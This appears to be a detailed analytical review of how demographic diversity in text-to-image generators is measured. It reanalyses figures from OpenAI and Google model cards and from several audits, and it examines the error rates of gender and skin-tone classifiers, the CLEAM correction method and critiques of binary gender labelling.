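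No fixed correction would solve this, because the gap can also be in the opposite direction. In DALL·E 3's images of groups, 88% of the people had light skin but only 81% were White, so at least 7% were light-skinned and not White. Many of them were probably among the 13% labelled East Asian. In its images of individuals, both shares are 90%, but equal totals don't establish that the same pictures make up both.

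The two measures also give different estimates of how much the newer model improved. Among individuals, the light-skinned share fell by 31 points and the White share by 23. The skin-tone figures also do not show that the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% of individuals and from 13% to 4% of groups, or that the Southeast Asian share rounds to zero for both models. OpenAI's description of the newer model's output as noticeably broader in race is true of the overall spread, but most of the change is a rise in the Black share from 0% to 19%.

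### Entropy scored prompt by prompt

OpenAI suggests that readers rely less on these shares than on the Shannon entropy and the percentage of prompts that gave more than one category in 20 attempts. The second number is the opposite of Google's measure of homogeneous prompts.

The published entropy for gender looks wrong at first. Among 4o's individuals, 79% were male and 21% female. The entropy of that split is:

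−(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.74

OpenAI reports an entropy of 0.27, which is probably the average of the entropies for each prompt. The other published numbers fit this. Only 46% of the prompts produced both men and women, so the other 54% have an entropy of zero. For the overall average to be 0.27, the mixed prompts must average about 0.59, which is roughly the entropy of a group with 17 people of one gender and 3 of the other.

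If every prompt had had the same 79:21 odds, the average over batches of 20 would have been about 0.70, and fewer than 1% of prompts would have produced only one gender. The model's actual odds must have varied widely from prompt to prompt.

The same comparison is possible for race and skin tone. The pooled column follows from the shares of individuals in the previous table.

| Attribute and model | Pooled entropy | Reported entropy | Prompts with more than one category |
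|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, DALL·E 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 35% |
| Gender, 4o | 0.74 | 0.27 | 46% |
| Race, DALL·E 3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 52% |
| Race, 4o | 0.53 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Skin tone, DALL·E 3 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 61% |
| Skin tone, 4o | 0.67 | 0.50 | 96% |

The reported entropy is lower than the pooled entropy in every row, as expected for an average over prompts, and the gap is by far the largest for gender. Much of 4o's variety in gender came from drawing men for some prompts and women for others, while most of its variety in skin tone appeared within single prompts. Gender is therefore the more diverse attribute in the pooled figures, but skin tone is more diverse among the images a user gets from one prompt.

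Group prompts score much higher than prompts for one person. With 4o image generation, every group prompt gave more than one gender, and the average entropy was 0.95. Part of the difference arises because group pictures contain more people. If a generator draws a woman one time in twenty, 20 pictures of one person will all show men about 36% of the time. Twenty pictures of three people show 60 people, and if the people in a picture vary independently, all 60 will be men only about 5% of the time. The group result is therefore weak evidence that 4o handles groups more fairly than individuals.

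OpenAI's figure for single-gender prompts (54%) and Google's (15.5%) can't be used to rank the two generators, because the companies used different prompts and may have used different classifiers and batch sizes.

OpenAI writes that its data does not imply a single correct balance of characteristics. It also says it would eventually like the people in its images to reflect the user's location more closely. Yet it treats higher entropy as progress, and entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares, whatever the make-up of the local population. OpenAI would need a measure that compares its output with a local reference to tell whether its images were coming closer to reflecting the user's location.

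### Prompts for which variety is a mistake

A developer can raise entropy by adding variety to every prompt, even when the prompt doesn't call for it. OpenAI therefore ran a separate test for what it calls ahistorical and unrealistic bias. Each prompt names a population whose characteristics OpenAI considers fixed by history ("The founding fathers") or by the description ("A stereotypical Indian person"). The score is the percentage of the time that the people in the images have the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%.

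For these prompts, lower diversity scores are better. OpenAI says a perfect generator would have an entropy of zero and no prompt whose images fall into more than one category. The test makes the diversity scores easier to interpret, since a model that assigned everyone a random race would do well on the usual entropy measure but badly on this test.

OpenAI says that 4o image generation "saturates" the test, meaning that there is little room left to improve on it. A score of 97% is consistent with that if the classifier errs about 3% of the time, because a flawless generator would then also score 97%. If the mismatches are instead real generator errors and independent of one another, about 46% of batches of 20 images would contain at least one. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the test has or how often its classifier errs, so either explanation could be correct.

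Expecting no variation in the race of the American founders is reasonable, but Indian people have a wide range of skin tones, so a set of pictures showing them with a single tone would be less realistic than a varied one. OpenAI requires no variation but does not specify in its description which attributes this covers. If skin tone is among them, images with uniform skin tones would score well on this test even though the main evaluation penalises that uniformity.

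The Imagen 3 Team looked for similar failures by hand, including mismatches for groups defined by history or culture. It reported that the model behaved as users would expect, but gave no score.

### Recent model cards without demographic figures

In 2025, OpenAI said that its future work would focus on raising entropy and the share of mixed prompts, and that it would use both as key measures of progress. Neither measure appears in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, published in April 2026, or in the card for the next version, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. The two cards also don't report any distribution of gender, race or skin tone.

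Both cards cover a different risk, that the model will produce forbidden images, such as sexual or violent ones. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce these images and measured how often its safety system failed to stop them. It failed on 1.09% of the prompts for one version of Images 2.5 and 1.41% for the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The forbidden categories include hateful images, but blocking all of them would not prevent a model from drawing every surgeon as a man.

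Google's documentation has a similar gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, compares seven systems on picture quality and editing skill but gives no figures for gender or skin tone. The only diversity among its evaluation methods is diversity of style in "non-natural images". Google DeepMind says elsewhere that it evaluates "representation" for Nano Banana 2, and its *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes specialised teams doing the same for Imagen 4. The company evidently still tests for something of the kind, but the Gemini card does not report the results. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* also lists a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, with a card updated in October 2026.

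Without these figures, outsiders cannot use the cards to check whether the improvements reported for Imagen 3 and 4o image generation continued. The omission does not show that the generators became less diverse or that the companies stopped measuring diversity.

### Two measures of "a person"

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, conducted an external audit of two commercial generators in January 2026: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model produced 400 images for each of four prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", all with the word "photorealistic" added), for a total of 3,200.

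Balestri concludes that both models have a strong "default white" bias, with more than 96% of the output White. That figure comes from DeepFace, a freely available face-analysis program that assigned a race to each face, and not from the skin-tone measurement named in the paper's title, which takes up much of its method. DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in the Nano Banana images and 96.9% of those in the GPT images White.

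Balestri's program measures skin tone separately. It evens out the picture's contrast and corrects its colours, treating the brightest parts of the background as white. It then locates the skin of the face, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It groups the skin pixels into four clusters by colour, averages the largest clusters, and finds the nearest colour on the Monk, Fitzpatrick and PERLA scales. PERLA has 11 steps, with higher numbers for lighter tones.

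| Prompt and model | Men | Average Monk tone | Fitzpatrick I–II | Fitzpatrick IV–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being", GPT | 99.2% | 3.50 | 89.3% | 0% |
| "a person", GPT | 63.7% | 3.52 | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| "an individual", GPT | 92.0% | 3.85 | 90.1% | 0.8% |
| "someone", GPT | 27.5% | 3.42 | 93.0% | 0% |
| "a human being", Nano Banana | 13.5% | 4.16 | 69.4% | 7.8% |
| "a person", Nano Banana | 1.0% | 5.14 | 28.4% | 17.9% |
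| "an individual", Nano Banana | 10.2% | 4.46 | 51.3% | 24.5% |
| "someone", Nano Banana | 0.5% | 4.49 | 69.2% | 11.0% |

GPT and Nano Banana differ by only one percentage point in their share of White people but much more in skin tone, which suggests that skin tone is not the evidence for "default white". Around 92% of GPT's people fall into the two lightest Fitzpatrick types, compared with 55% of Nano Banana's. Types IV to VI make up about 0.25% of GPT's people and 15% of Nano Banana's.

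The counts implied by the percentages conflict more directly. The skin-tone program placed about 245 Nano Banana images at type IV or darker, but DeepFace gave only 65 of that model's images a label other than White. At least 180 images, or 11% of the model's output, therefore show someone whom DeepFace labelled White and the other program placed at type IV or darker. It placed about 33 of the 245 at type V or VI, but DeepFace labelled nobody in Nano Banana's images Black.

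The two programs also disagree about GPT's images, but in the opposite direction. DeepFace labelled 38 of the people in them Black, while the colour program rated only about four people as skin type IV or darker. It therefore placed at least about 34 of the 38 at type III or lighter.

Some disagreement is natural, because a White person may be tanned and a Black person may have light skin. But this is unlikely to explain 34 of the 38 people. Either DeepFace mislabelled many of them or the colour program measured their skin as too light, and Balestri reports no human labels that would show which.

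The colour program may be inaccurate. Evening out the contrast changes lightness, the main difference between the tones. The white reference works only if something in the background is white, so a beige wall or a dark studio backdrop would skew the correction. Balestri checked the corrected images by eye, which can catch an odd colour cast but not a shift of one or two tones. The paper also gives two formulas for the distance between colours, which can give different tones for the same face.

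Nano Banana's result for "a person" repeats a pattern from DALL-Eval. The average tone is 5.14 with a standard deviation of only 0.61, so most of the 400 people must be at or next to tone 5, where nearest-colour matching tends to put light and mid-toned faces. DeepFace labels almost all of the model's people White, although the average alone would place Nano Banana's default person in the middle of the scale.

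The safest reading is that DeepFace classified nearly everyone as White, and that GPT Image 1.5 also generated mostly light-skinned people. The skin-tone data support the claim about Nano Banana much less strongly. OpenAI reported 67% White individuals for 4o image generation, but the 96.9% figure does not show that its generators have since become less varied, because Balestri's test of a later model used different race categories and only four prompts, none of which mention a job or mood.

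The gender results are much clearer. Nano Banana drew women 93.7% of the time, and GPT drew men 70.6% of the time. Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women, which is far from the rate for either one. The share of men in GPT's images also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, falling from 99.2% for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone". With 400 images per prompt, chance cannot explain a difference of that size, so an auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have reported a very different result depending on which one they chose.

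Balestri also finds that women had darker measured skin than men and suggests makeup as a partial cause, since blush and contouring add warmth to the cheeks that the program measures as skin. This is plausible, and it would mean that different makeup could change a skin-tone score. However, not all the averages by prompt fit the pattern of darker measured skin in women. GPT's average skin tone was lightest for "someone", the only one of its prompts that gave mostly women, and darkest for "an individual", which gave 92% men.

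### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether successive versions of Stable Diffusion improve. They generated 8,000 images with four versions, using 20 occupations, five wordings per occupation and 20 images per wording for each version. Half of the occupations have historically been held mostly by men and half mostly by women. They also included 100 images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the Stable Diffusion images male.

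Gupta and Brown calculated a stereotype score for each occupation, the distance between its male share and 50%, and averaged the scores over the occupations. They also compared the share of women with American workforce statistics.

| Version | Male | Stereotype score | Share of women compared with the workforce | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 points | 56.7% |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 points | 57.1% |
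| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 points | 60.7% |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 points | 62.0% |

Whether newer models are fairer depends on the measure. SD 3 Medium, the newest, has the lowest male share and comes closest to matching the workforce. However, its stereotype score is no better than SD 1.5's, and it generates White people more often than the other models do. SD 2.1 and SDXL do worse than SD 1.5 on every measure, although most of SD 2.1's differences are under one point.

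SD 3 Medium lowered its overall male share mostly by drawing more women in occupations that women have historically held. Men made up 45.2% of the images for those ten occupations, down from 65.5% with SDXL. The overall share implies that men still made up about 95% of the images for the other ten. For pilots, the male share rose from 80–88% in the earlier versions to 98%. Pooling the two sets of occupations again hides the difference between them, because the extra women in one offset the men in the other.

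The stereotype score also has a weakness, which is that it measures how even the gender split is within each occupation rather than how realistic it is. Most of these 20 occupations are far from even in the workforce, so a generator that matched the workforce figures exactly would score about 31, even though women would be about half of the people it depicted overall. SD 1.5 and SD 3 Medium both have lower, and therefore better, scores while underrepresenting women by 20 points or more.

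Occupational statistics also make realism look better defined than it is. Gupta and Brown use a figure of 48% women for "scientist", but this combines fields that range from about 20% in physics to about 75% in psychology. For "cleaner", they average janitors (about 29% women) and housekeeping staff (about 89%). They point out that the models' 8–20% is below even the figure for janitors.

They also found that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the male share over the five wordings rose from an average of 9.6 points for SD 1.5 to 13.3 for SD 3 Medium. With only 20 images per wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an occupation that is half male and about 5 for one that is 95% male, if the images are independent. Much of the measured variation may therefore be noise. Some of the increase may be noise too, because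 several occupations were closer to an even split in SD 3 Medium, where the noise is greatest. Balestri's results for GPT are much better evidence that wording matters.

Gupta and Brown present their comparison with GPT-image-1 as preliminary. It covers five occupations, with one wording and 20 images for each. They report that 68.5% of the images were male, which is impossible for 100 images with one label each, and the shares they list for the five occupations average 70%. The Stable Diffusion versions averaged about 84% male for the same occupations. But Gupta and Brown chose these five after seeing the Stable Diffusion results, to pick the most stereotyped ones, which makes any other generator likely to look better by comparison.

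Unlike Balestri, Gupta and Brown checked some of DeepFace's labels. One of them looked at 50 random images and agreed with the gender label on 48, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 87% to 99%. They argue that no plausible classifier error could explain a male share of 76.4%, and the arithmetic supports this. If half the people were really women, DeepFace would have to mistake more than half of the women for men.

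Their most surprising result is less certain. For the ten occupations that women have historically held, DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the images male. An even split would produce that figure if DeepFace mistook about 15% of the women for men and no men for women. If the 50 checked images had the same mix as the whole set, only about 12 showed women, too few to rule out a 15% error rate.

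## Gender-presentation classifiers tested against human labels

Measuring how often a classifier mistakes women for men requires human labels for far more images than the 50 that Gupta and Brown checked. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,000 generated images and used the labels to test seven classifiers from earlier audits. All seven were more accurate for men than for women, and some gave badly wrong diversity scores even though they labelled nearly all the images correctly.

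### Six thousand hand-labelled images

Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts covering professions, personality traits, activities, objects and places, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". They generated 20 images per prompt with each of three models: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two annotators independently labelled every image, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, then discussed the images they disagreed on.

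| Generator | Women | Men | No readable gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 12.90% | 68.80% | 18.30% |
| SD3 | 20.00% | 72.80% | 7.20% |
| Dreamlike | 39.15% | 48.90% | 11.95% |
| All three | 24.02% | 63.50% | 12.48% |

The images with no readable gender mostly showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face was hidden or blurred. Lyu and colleagues call these images "low-quality", and also put an image in this group if the annotators still disagreed about the person's gender after discussing it. A separate category, "Others", covered cases such as non-binary people, but the three shares in the table add up to 100%, so no image ended up there. An image of a person of ambiguous appearance could therefore be excluded from the test as "low-quality", and the accuracy figures below apply only to people whom both annotators read as a man or a woman.

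### Accurate labels, wrong scores

Lyu and colleagues' bias score is twice the per-prompt MAD for gender, so 0 means an even split for every prompt and 1 means every prompt produced images of only one gender. With the human labels, SDXL scored 0.752, SD3 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631.

The last column below shows how far each classifier's score was from the human one across the generators.

| Classifier | Readable images kept | Unreadable images rejected | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Error in bias score |
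|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% to −4.0% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +8.8% to +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +4.7% to +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +3.4% to +5.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% | −5.9% to +2.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% | −2.9% to +0.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% | −5.6% to +1.5% |

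CLIP-Prob produces the most accurate labels but the least accurate bias scores. It labels images with CLIP and discards any for which CLIP's confidence is below 90%. An earlier study that used it reported 98% agreement with human labels. Lyu and colleagues found almost the same accuracy, but CLIP-Prob reached it by discarding 4,244 of roughly 5,250 readable images. It gave the generator Dreamlike a bias score of 0.801, which is 26.95% too high, and ranked it second most biased when it was the least biased.

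The small number of remaining images probably explains much of this error. CLIP-Prob kept an average of three or four readable images per prompt and generator, compared with 17 or 18 before filtering. Small batches inflate this score, as they do MAD. A generator with 50/50 odds would score about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt but 0.5 with three. Discarding images therefore raises the score even if every remaining label is correct. The increase should be largest for the most balanced generator, and Dreamlike did have the largest error.

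Cho and colleagues used BLIP-2 for DALL-Eval, where it agreed with an expert on 99.2% of the images the expert could label. Lyu and colleagues tested a version that gave no usable answer for more than a third of the readable images and labelled 96.6% of the rest correctly.

MiVOLO, a program that estimates age and gender, came closest to the human labels on the overall bias score but was less accurate than FairFace on individual prompts. On a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men), its scores for individual prompts differed from the human results by an average of 0.158 for SDXL and 0.209 for Dreamlike, compared with 0.092 and 0.108 for FairFace. MiVOLO's overall score was close to the human one partly because its errors on different prompts cancelled out.

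Lyu and colleagues then built their own classifier, CLIP-Enhance. It rejects images with no clear face or with a second prominent person, crops the rest to the main figure, and uses CLIP to classify that figure's gender. Its bias scores were within 1.3% of those from human labels for all three generators. However, they designed it after studying errors on these 6,000 images and tested it on the same images, so it may do worse on others.

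Filtering also affects how far to trust other audits. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace set to return a label even when it found no face. They report that it detected a face in all 8,100 images, but their generators included SDXL, and Lyu and colleagues could not read the gender in nearly one in five SDXL images. The two studies used different prompts, so the share of unreadable images in Gupta and Brown's set could be much lower.

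### What unequal errors do to a count

How far unequal errors distort a count depends on the true mix of men and women. Let *p* be the true share of men, *m* the classifier's accuracy for men and *f* its accuracy for women. The men it labels correctly and the women it mistakes for men together make up the measured share of men:

measured share = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

For FairFace and a truly even set, this is 0.5 × 0.9869 + 0.5 × 0.1174, or about 55% men. For CLIP-Uncertain, it is 0.5 × 0.9647 + 0.5 × 0.6262, or about 80%. The formula gives these results for other sets:

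| True share of men | FairFace | Face++ | CLIP-Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| 30% | 38% | 45% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 61% | 80% |
| 70% | 73% | 76% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 93% |

FairFace estimates the share of men almost exactly in a set of images that is 90% male, but reports twice the true share in a set that is 10% male. Images from a prompt that produces mostly women will therefore look more mixed than they are.

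The effect is even larger for the share of homogeneous prompts, because a single wrong label makes a homogeneous batch look mixed. Suppose a generator draws only women for one prompt and only men for another, with 20 images each. If FairFace's errors are independent, it will label all 20 women correctly about 8% of the time and all 20 men about 77% of the time. The auditor would usually miss that the first prompt produces only women. Errors within a prompt are probably correlated because the images resemble one another, so the real gap may be smaller.

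A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. FairFace was 95.8% accurate overall, but about 73% of the readable people were men, for whom it works better. With the same error rates, it would be 93.5% accurate on a set with equal numbers of men and women.

### Recovering the true share

An auditor who knows both accuracy rates can solve the formula for the true share of men:

*p* = (measured share − (1 − *f*)) / (*m* + *f* − 1)

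With FairFace's rates, a measured share of 55.2% becomes 50%, and a measured share of exactly 50% becomes 44%.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, developed this correction into a method called CLEAM. They run the classifier on 30 batches of 400 images, average the measured shares and apply the formula to the average. They calculate a 95% interval from the variation between batches and correct it in the same way. They also describe an extension to three or more categories, which replaces the two accuracy rates with a table of how often each true category receives each label.

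To test CLEAM, Teo and colleagues had four workers label each image from three generators. Two of these, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, produce faces without a prompt. According to the workers' labels, 64.2% of the people in StyleGAN2's images were women. A classifier with an accuracy of 94.7% for women and 98.3% for men measured 61.0%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, with accuracies of 80.1% and 91.9%, measured 53.2%, and Teo and colleagues report a corrected value of 63.6%. Applying CLEAM's formula to their published figures gives 62.6% instead, but both values are much closer to 64.2% than the uncorrected measurement.

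The third generator was Stable Diffusion, and the classifier was CLIP. Each prompt began with "A photo with the face of". The table shows the share of women, and its last column applies the formula to the published accuracies of 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men.

| End of prompt | Human labels | CLIP | CLEAM, as reported | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
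| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The reported corrections again differ slightly from those the formula gives, but both are closer to the human labels than the uncorrected figures are. The human labels also show that wording can change what a generator draws. Replacing "one person" with "a person" raised the human-labeled share of women from 22.6% to 54.8%, a change that classifier error cannot explain.

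Teo and colleagues note that some published methods for making generators fairer report improvements smaller than the measurement errors they found. Such improvements can still be real. If a classifier makes the same kinds of errors before and after a change to the generator, the errors mostly affect the measured shares and not the difference between them. In their reanalysis of one such method, the share of women fell 4.7 points without correction for classifier error (from 72.7% to 68.0%) and 4.8 points with it (from 73.8% to 69.0%).

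The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *m* + *f* − 1. For FairFace, this factor is 0.87, so a 30-point improvement would be measured as about 26 points. For CLIP-Uncertain, it is 0.34, so the same improvement would be measured as about 10 points.

### When the correction fails

The accuracy rates must come from images like the ones in the audit, and Teo and colleagues warn that a poor match would make the correction inaccurate. For Stable Diffusion, they measured CLIP's accuracy on photographs of celebrities and confirmed that it was close to CLIP's accuracy on the generated faces. Their prompts asked for a photo of a face, however, which kept the two sets similar. CLIP's accuracy for women was at least 97% in their tests of face photos but 90.2% on Lyu and colleagues' more varied images.

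The rates also have to be the same for every prompt. If a classifier misreads women in firefighters' helmets more often than women in nurses' uniforms, applying a single rate will correct too little for firefighters and too much for nurses. The same problem arises if accuracy varies with skin tone, as it did in *Gender Shades*.

CLEAM's derivation assumes that the generator produces some people of each gender, but 95 of Lyu and colleagues' 300 combinations of prompt and generator gave only men. Near such extremes, the formula can produce impossible results. If a prompt gives only women, FairFace can be expected to mislabel about 12% of them as male. If it mislabels only 5%, the corrected share of men is −8%.

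Small samples make such results more likely. Teo and colleagues found that errors grew slightly as they reduced the batches from 400 images towards 100, and many audits generate only 9 or 20 images per prompt. A weak classifier makes the problem worse because the correction divides by *m* + *f* − 1, which is smaller for a less accurate classifier. For CLIP-Uncertain, this division turns a chance error of one percentage point into an error of three.

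CLEAM's intervals can also be too narrow. They leave out the uncertainty in the accuracy rates, which is very large when an auditor estimates a rate from only a dozen women. The tests used 30 batches of 400 images, or 12,000 in total. Teo and colleagues had labelled fewer images than that for every generator, so the batches must have overlapped. The intervals therefore describe repeated measurements of the same images better than they describe the generator's future output.

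Corrections of this kind can fix a total but cannot identify which images the classifier mislabelled. An auditor cannot use them to determine whether a particular prompt produced only women, or whether the women in the images looked younger than the men.

### Treating the prompt as the right answer

Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so some researchers state the gender in the prompt and check whether the classifier's label matches it. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) generated images of groups from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". They kept only the images in which a face detector found the right number of faces, which left 1,832 faces. FairFace's gender label matched the prompt for 99.7% of them, CLIP's for 99.9% and DeepFace's for 92.7%.

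Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used the same approach in an audit of 56,000 faces from eight generators. They found that prompts for negative emotions, such as anger or fear, produced more men. A classifier that misclassified angry women as men could have caused this, so they tested FairFace on faces whose prompts stated both a gender and an emotion. FairFace correctly classified at least 97% of each gender under every emotion, which makes that explanation unlikely for faces with clear gender cues.

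These tests are much less informative about people whose gender is hard to read. A generator prompted for a woman is likely to produce the features associated with women in its training images, and classifiers are trained on similar images. A high score means that the generator and the classifier associate the same features with "woman". Audit prompts do not mention gender and may produce faces whose gender is less clear.

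FairFace's accuracy for women was 88.3% on the images from Lyu and colleagues' gender-neutral prompts. Lyu and colleagues also used different generators and kept less tidy pictures, so the type of prompt is not the only possible reason for the gap. The choice of test affects how much a measured share must be corrected. If accuracy is 99.7% for both genders, a measured share of 50% men needs no correction, but with Lyu and colleagues' rates the corrected share is 44%.

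### People with unclear gender cues

Classifiers and people may treat unclear figures differently. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used an AI system to judge whether the person in each of 965 images was a man. A human rater agreed on 135 of 140 images. The disagreements were mostly about people with ambiguous cues, such as a hidden face, and the human was more willing to infer a gender in those cases. A yes-or-no question has no separate answer for unclear figures, so a system may count them as women when it detects too little evidence that they are men.

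The labels available to a classifier can greatly affect its results. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), researchers had three AI models label gender in 3 million image crops from the web, with "unclear" as an option. All three models chose "unclear" for 735,713 crops, about as many as they agreed were male (703,756) or female (739,915). A classifier with only two labels would have assigned a gender to all of the "unclear" crops. The share of "unclear" labels would be much lower for generated portraits, because the option also covered crops with no visible person.

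Androgynous people seem to be rare in generated images. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports no androgynous figures in hand-labelled images of hospital staff from six generators. The images that could not be classified mainly showed two people or none. The labellers agreed unanimously on gender even when surgical masks and head coverings hid part of the face. These results cover only hospital professions, but they suggest that ambiguous figures cause little of the error in current counts.

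That rarity is a lack of diversity that a score with two categories cannot detect, because a generator that draws equal numbers of very masculine men and very feminine women gets a perfect score.

### The objection to two labels

Critics object to how gender classifiers define gender as well as to their error rates. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Os Keyes (2018) reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that most of it treated gender as binary, fixed and visible in the body, which excludes many transgender people. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial services on photographs whose hashtags stated the person's gender. The services did worse on transgender people than on others, and they misclassified every non-binary person because they had no non-binary label.

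Part of this objection does not apply to generated images. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that a classifier cannot misgender a generated figure, because there is no real person to be harmed or to have authority over the label. Wei and colleagues similarly defend their two labels as measuring how gender is "visually encoded in model outputs", not anyone's identity.

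This is a good defence of a narrow claim, such as "most viewers would see 70% of these people as men". Without such labels, an auditor could hardly show that a generator draws nearly all managers as men. But the 2026 paper adds that anyone making such a claim must say what it means to "look like" a man. The defence also doesn't support calling an even split between two labels gender diversity, because it gives no reason to leave out people who fit neither.

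A count also cannot show how a generator depicts the people it includes. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) examined images of non-cisgender people (those whose gender differs from the sex they were assigned at birth) and found that generators often stereotype or sexualise them. A classifier would give the same label to a sexualised picture of a transgender woman and a respectful one. The researchers surveyed and interviewed people from the groups concerned to learn which portrayals were harmful.

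### Hair, make-up and clothing

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) investigated why gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. Cropping out the hair did not remove the gap, so differences in hair length were not the main cause. Lip and eye make-up, however, strongly pushed a classifier towards the label "female". The study used real photographs and older classifiers, but it suggests that the amount of make-up in generated images could affect their measured gender balance.

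Clothing is closely tied to gender in the generators themselves. All three of Lyu and colleagues' models drew only men for prompts that mentioned a suit, a tie or a cigar. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) measures this kind of link directly by comparing how often items such as shirts and dresses appear in images prompted with "a man" and with "a woman". This can reveal a generator that draws women in a narrow range of clothes, which a count of men and women would miss. The prompts use only two genders, a limit the paper acknowledges.

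Classifiers also differ in how much of this evidence they can use. FairFace labels a cropped face, while CLIP normally receives the whole picture and can also use the clothes and setting. This extra context may help CLIP when a face is partly hidden, but could also lead it to label a short-haired woman in a suit as a man. The risk is greater for clothing considered feminine in one culture and masculine in another.

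Developers who use these labels as a target could make the problem worse. Adding make-up and long hair to the women in a generator's pictures would reduce the number of women that a classifier mistakes for men. The measured gender balance would improve even if the generator drew no more women than before, and the women would look more alike.

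## Skin-tone classifiers tested against human raters

Skin tone is harder to judge from a picture than apparent gender. Lighting, the camera and the artistic style all change the colour of the skin in the picture, while hair, clothes and facial features remain recognisable even in poor light.

Researchers have tested gender classifiers by naming a gender in the prompt and treating it as the correct label, but this doesn't work well for skin tone because generators often don't produce the requested tone. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) asked three generators for people with one of six skin tones, and human raters judged that only 56% to 61% of the pictures showed the requested tone. The scenery in the prompt also affected skin tone. When the prompt specified pale skin, one of the generators, FLUX.1-dev, produced it in 24.5% of all pictures but in 82.5% (33 of 40) of those with snow or a night setting.

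### Light, make-up and style

One portrait in Lu's collection shows a woman whose visible skin looks mostly red under strong red light. A small patch in dimmer light at the centre of her face suggests that she is pale, but software that averages the skin's pixels would miss it. In two other portraits, all six automatic methods in Lu's test labelled a backlit person with brown skin as dark, and five of the six labelled a person with tan skin and bright reflections across the face as light.

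Colour grading, the overall tint of a picture, causes similar errors. Golden skin in a golden picture could be light brown skin in neutral light or paler skin under an orange tint. A generated portrait has no sitter, so nobody can measure the person's skin to find out which.

Make-up affects how viewers perceive skin tone as well as the pixel values in an image. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, cite research in which redder lips made a face's skin look lighter and darker lips made it look darker. Studies of generated people report mixed results on the relationship between gender and skin tone. Balestri measured darker skin in women than in men, while *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* reports lighter skin among people classified as Black in stereotypically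 female jobs, such as nail technician.

### Photographs compared with instrument readings

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues tested how well software can measure skin lightness from photographs (*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, 2021). They measured the lightness of 345 Black and White volunteers' cheeks with a colormeter, a handheld instrument with its own light, and compared the readings with the lightness of the skin pixels in about 18 photographs of each person. All the photographs were taken at one test facility under standard office lighting, but with different cameras and often in different years.

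On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the gap between a person's lightest and darkest photographs averaged 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers. The two groups' average lightness differed by only 13 units. A gap between extremes overstates the typical error because it grows with the number of photographs. If the readings followed a bell curve, a gap of 38 units across 18 photographs would mean a standard deviation of about 10, which is still about the difference in lightness between Monk tones 4 and 5.

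Skin tone measured from pixels matched instrument readings much more closely when photographic conditions were better controlled. The correlation was 0.45 for the full set of photographs, 0.78 for photographs from a single day with an adjustment for each camera, and 0.92 with one camera and a neutral grey background for correcting the exposure. An auditor cannot repeat that correction on a generated image because nobody knows what shade a grey wall in it is supposed to be.

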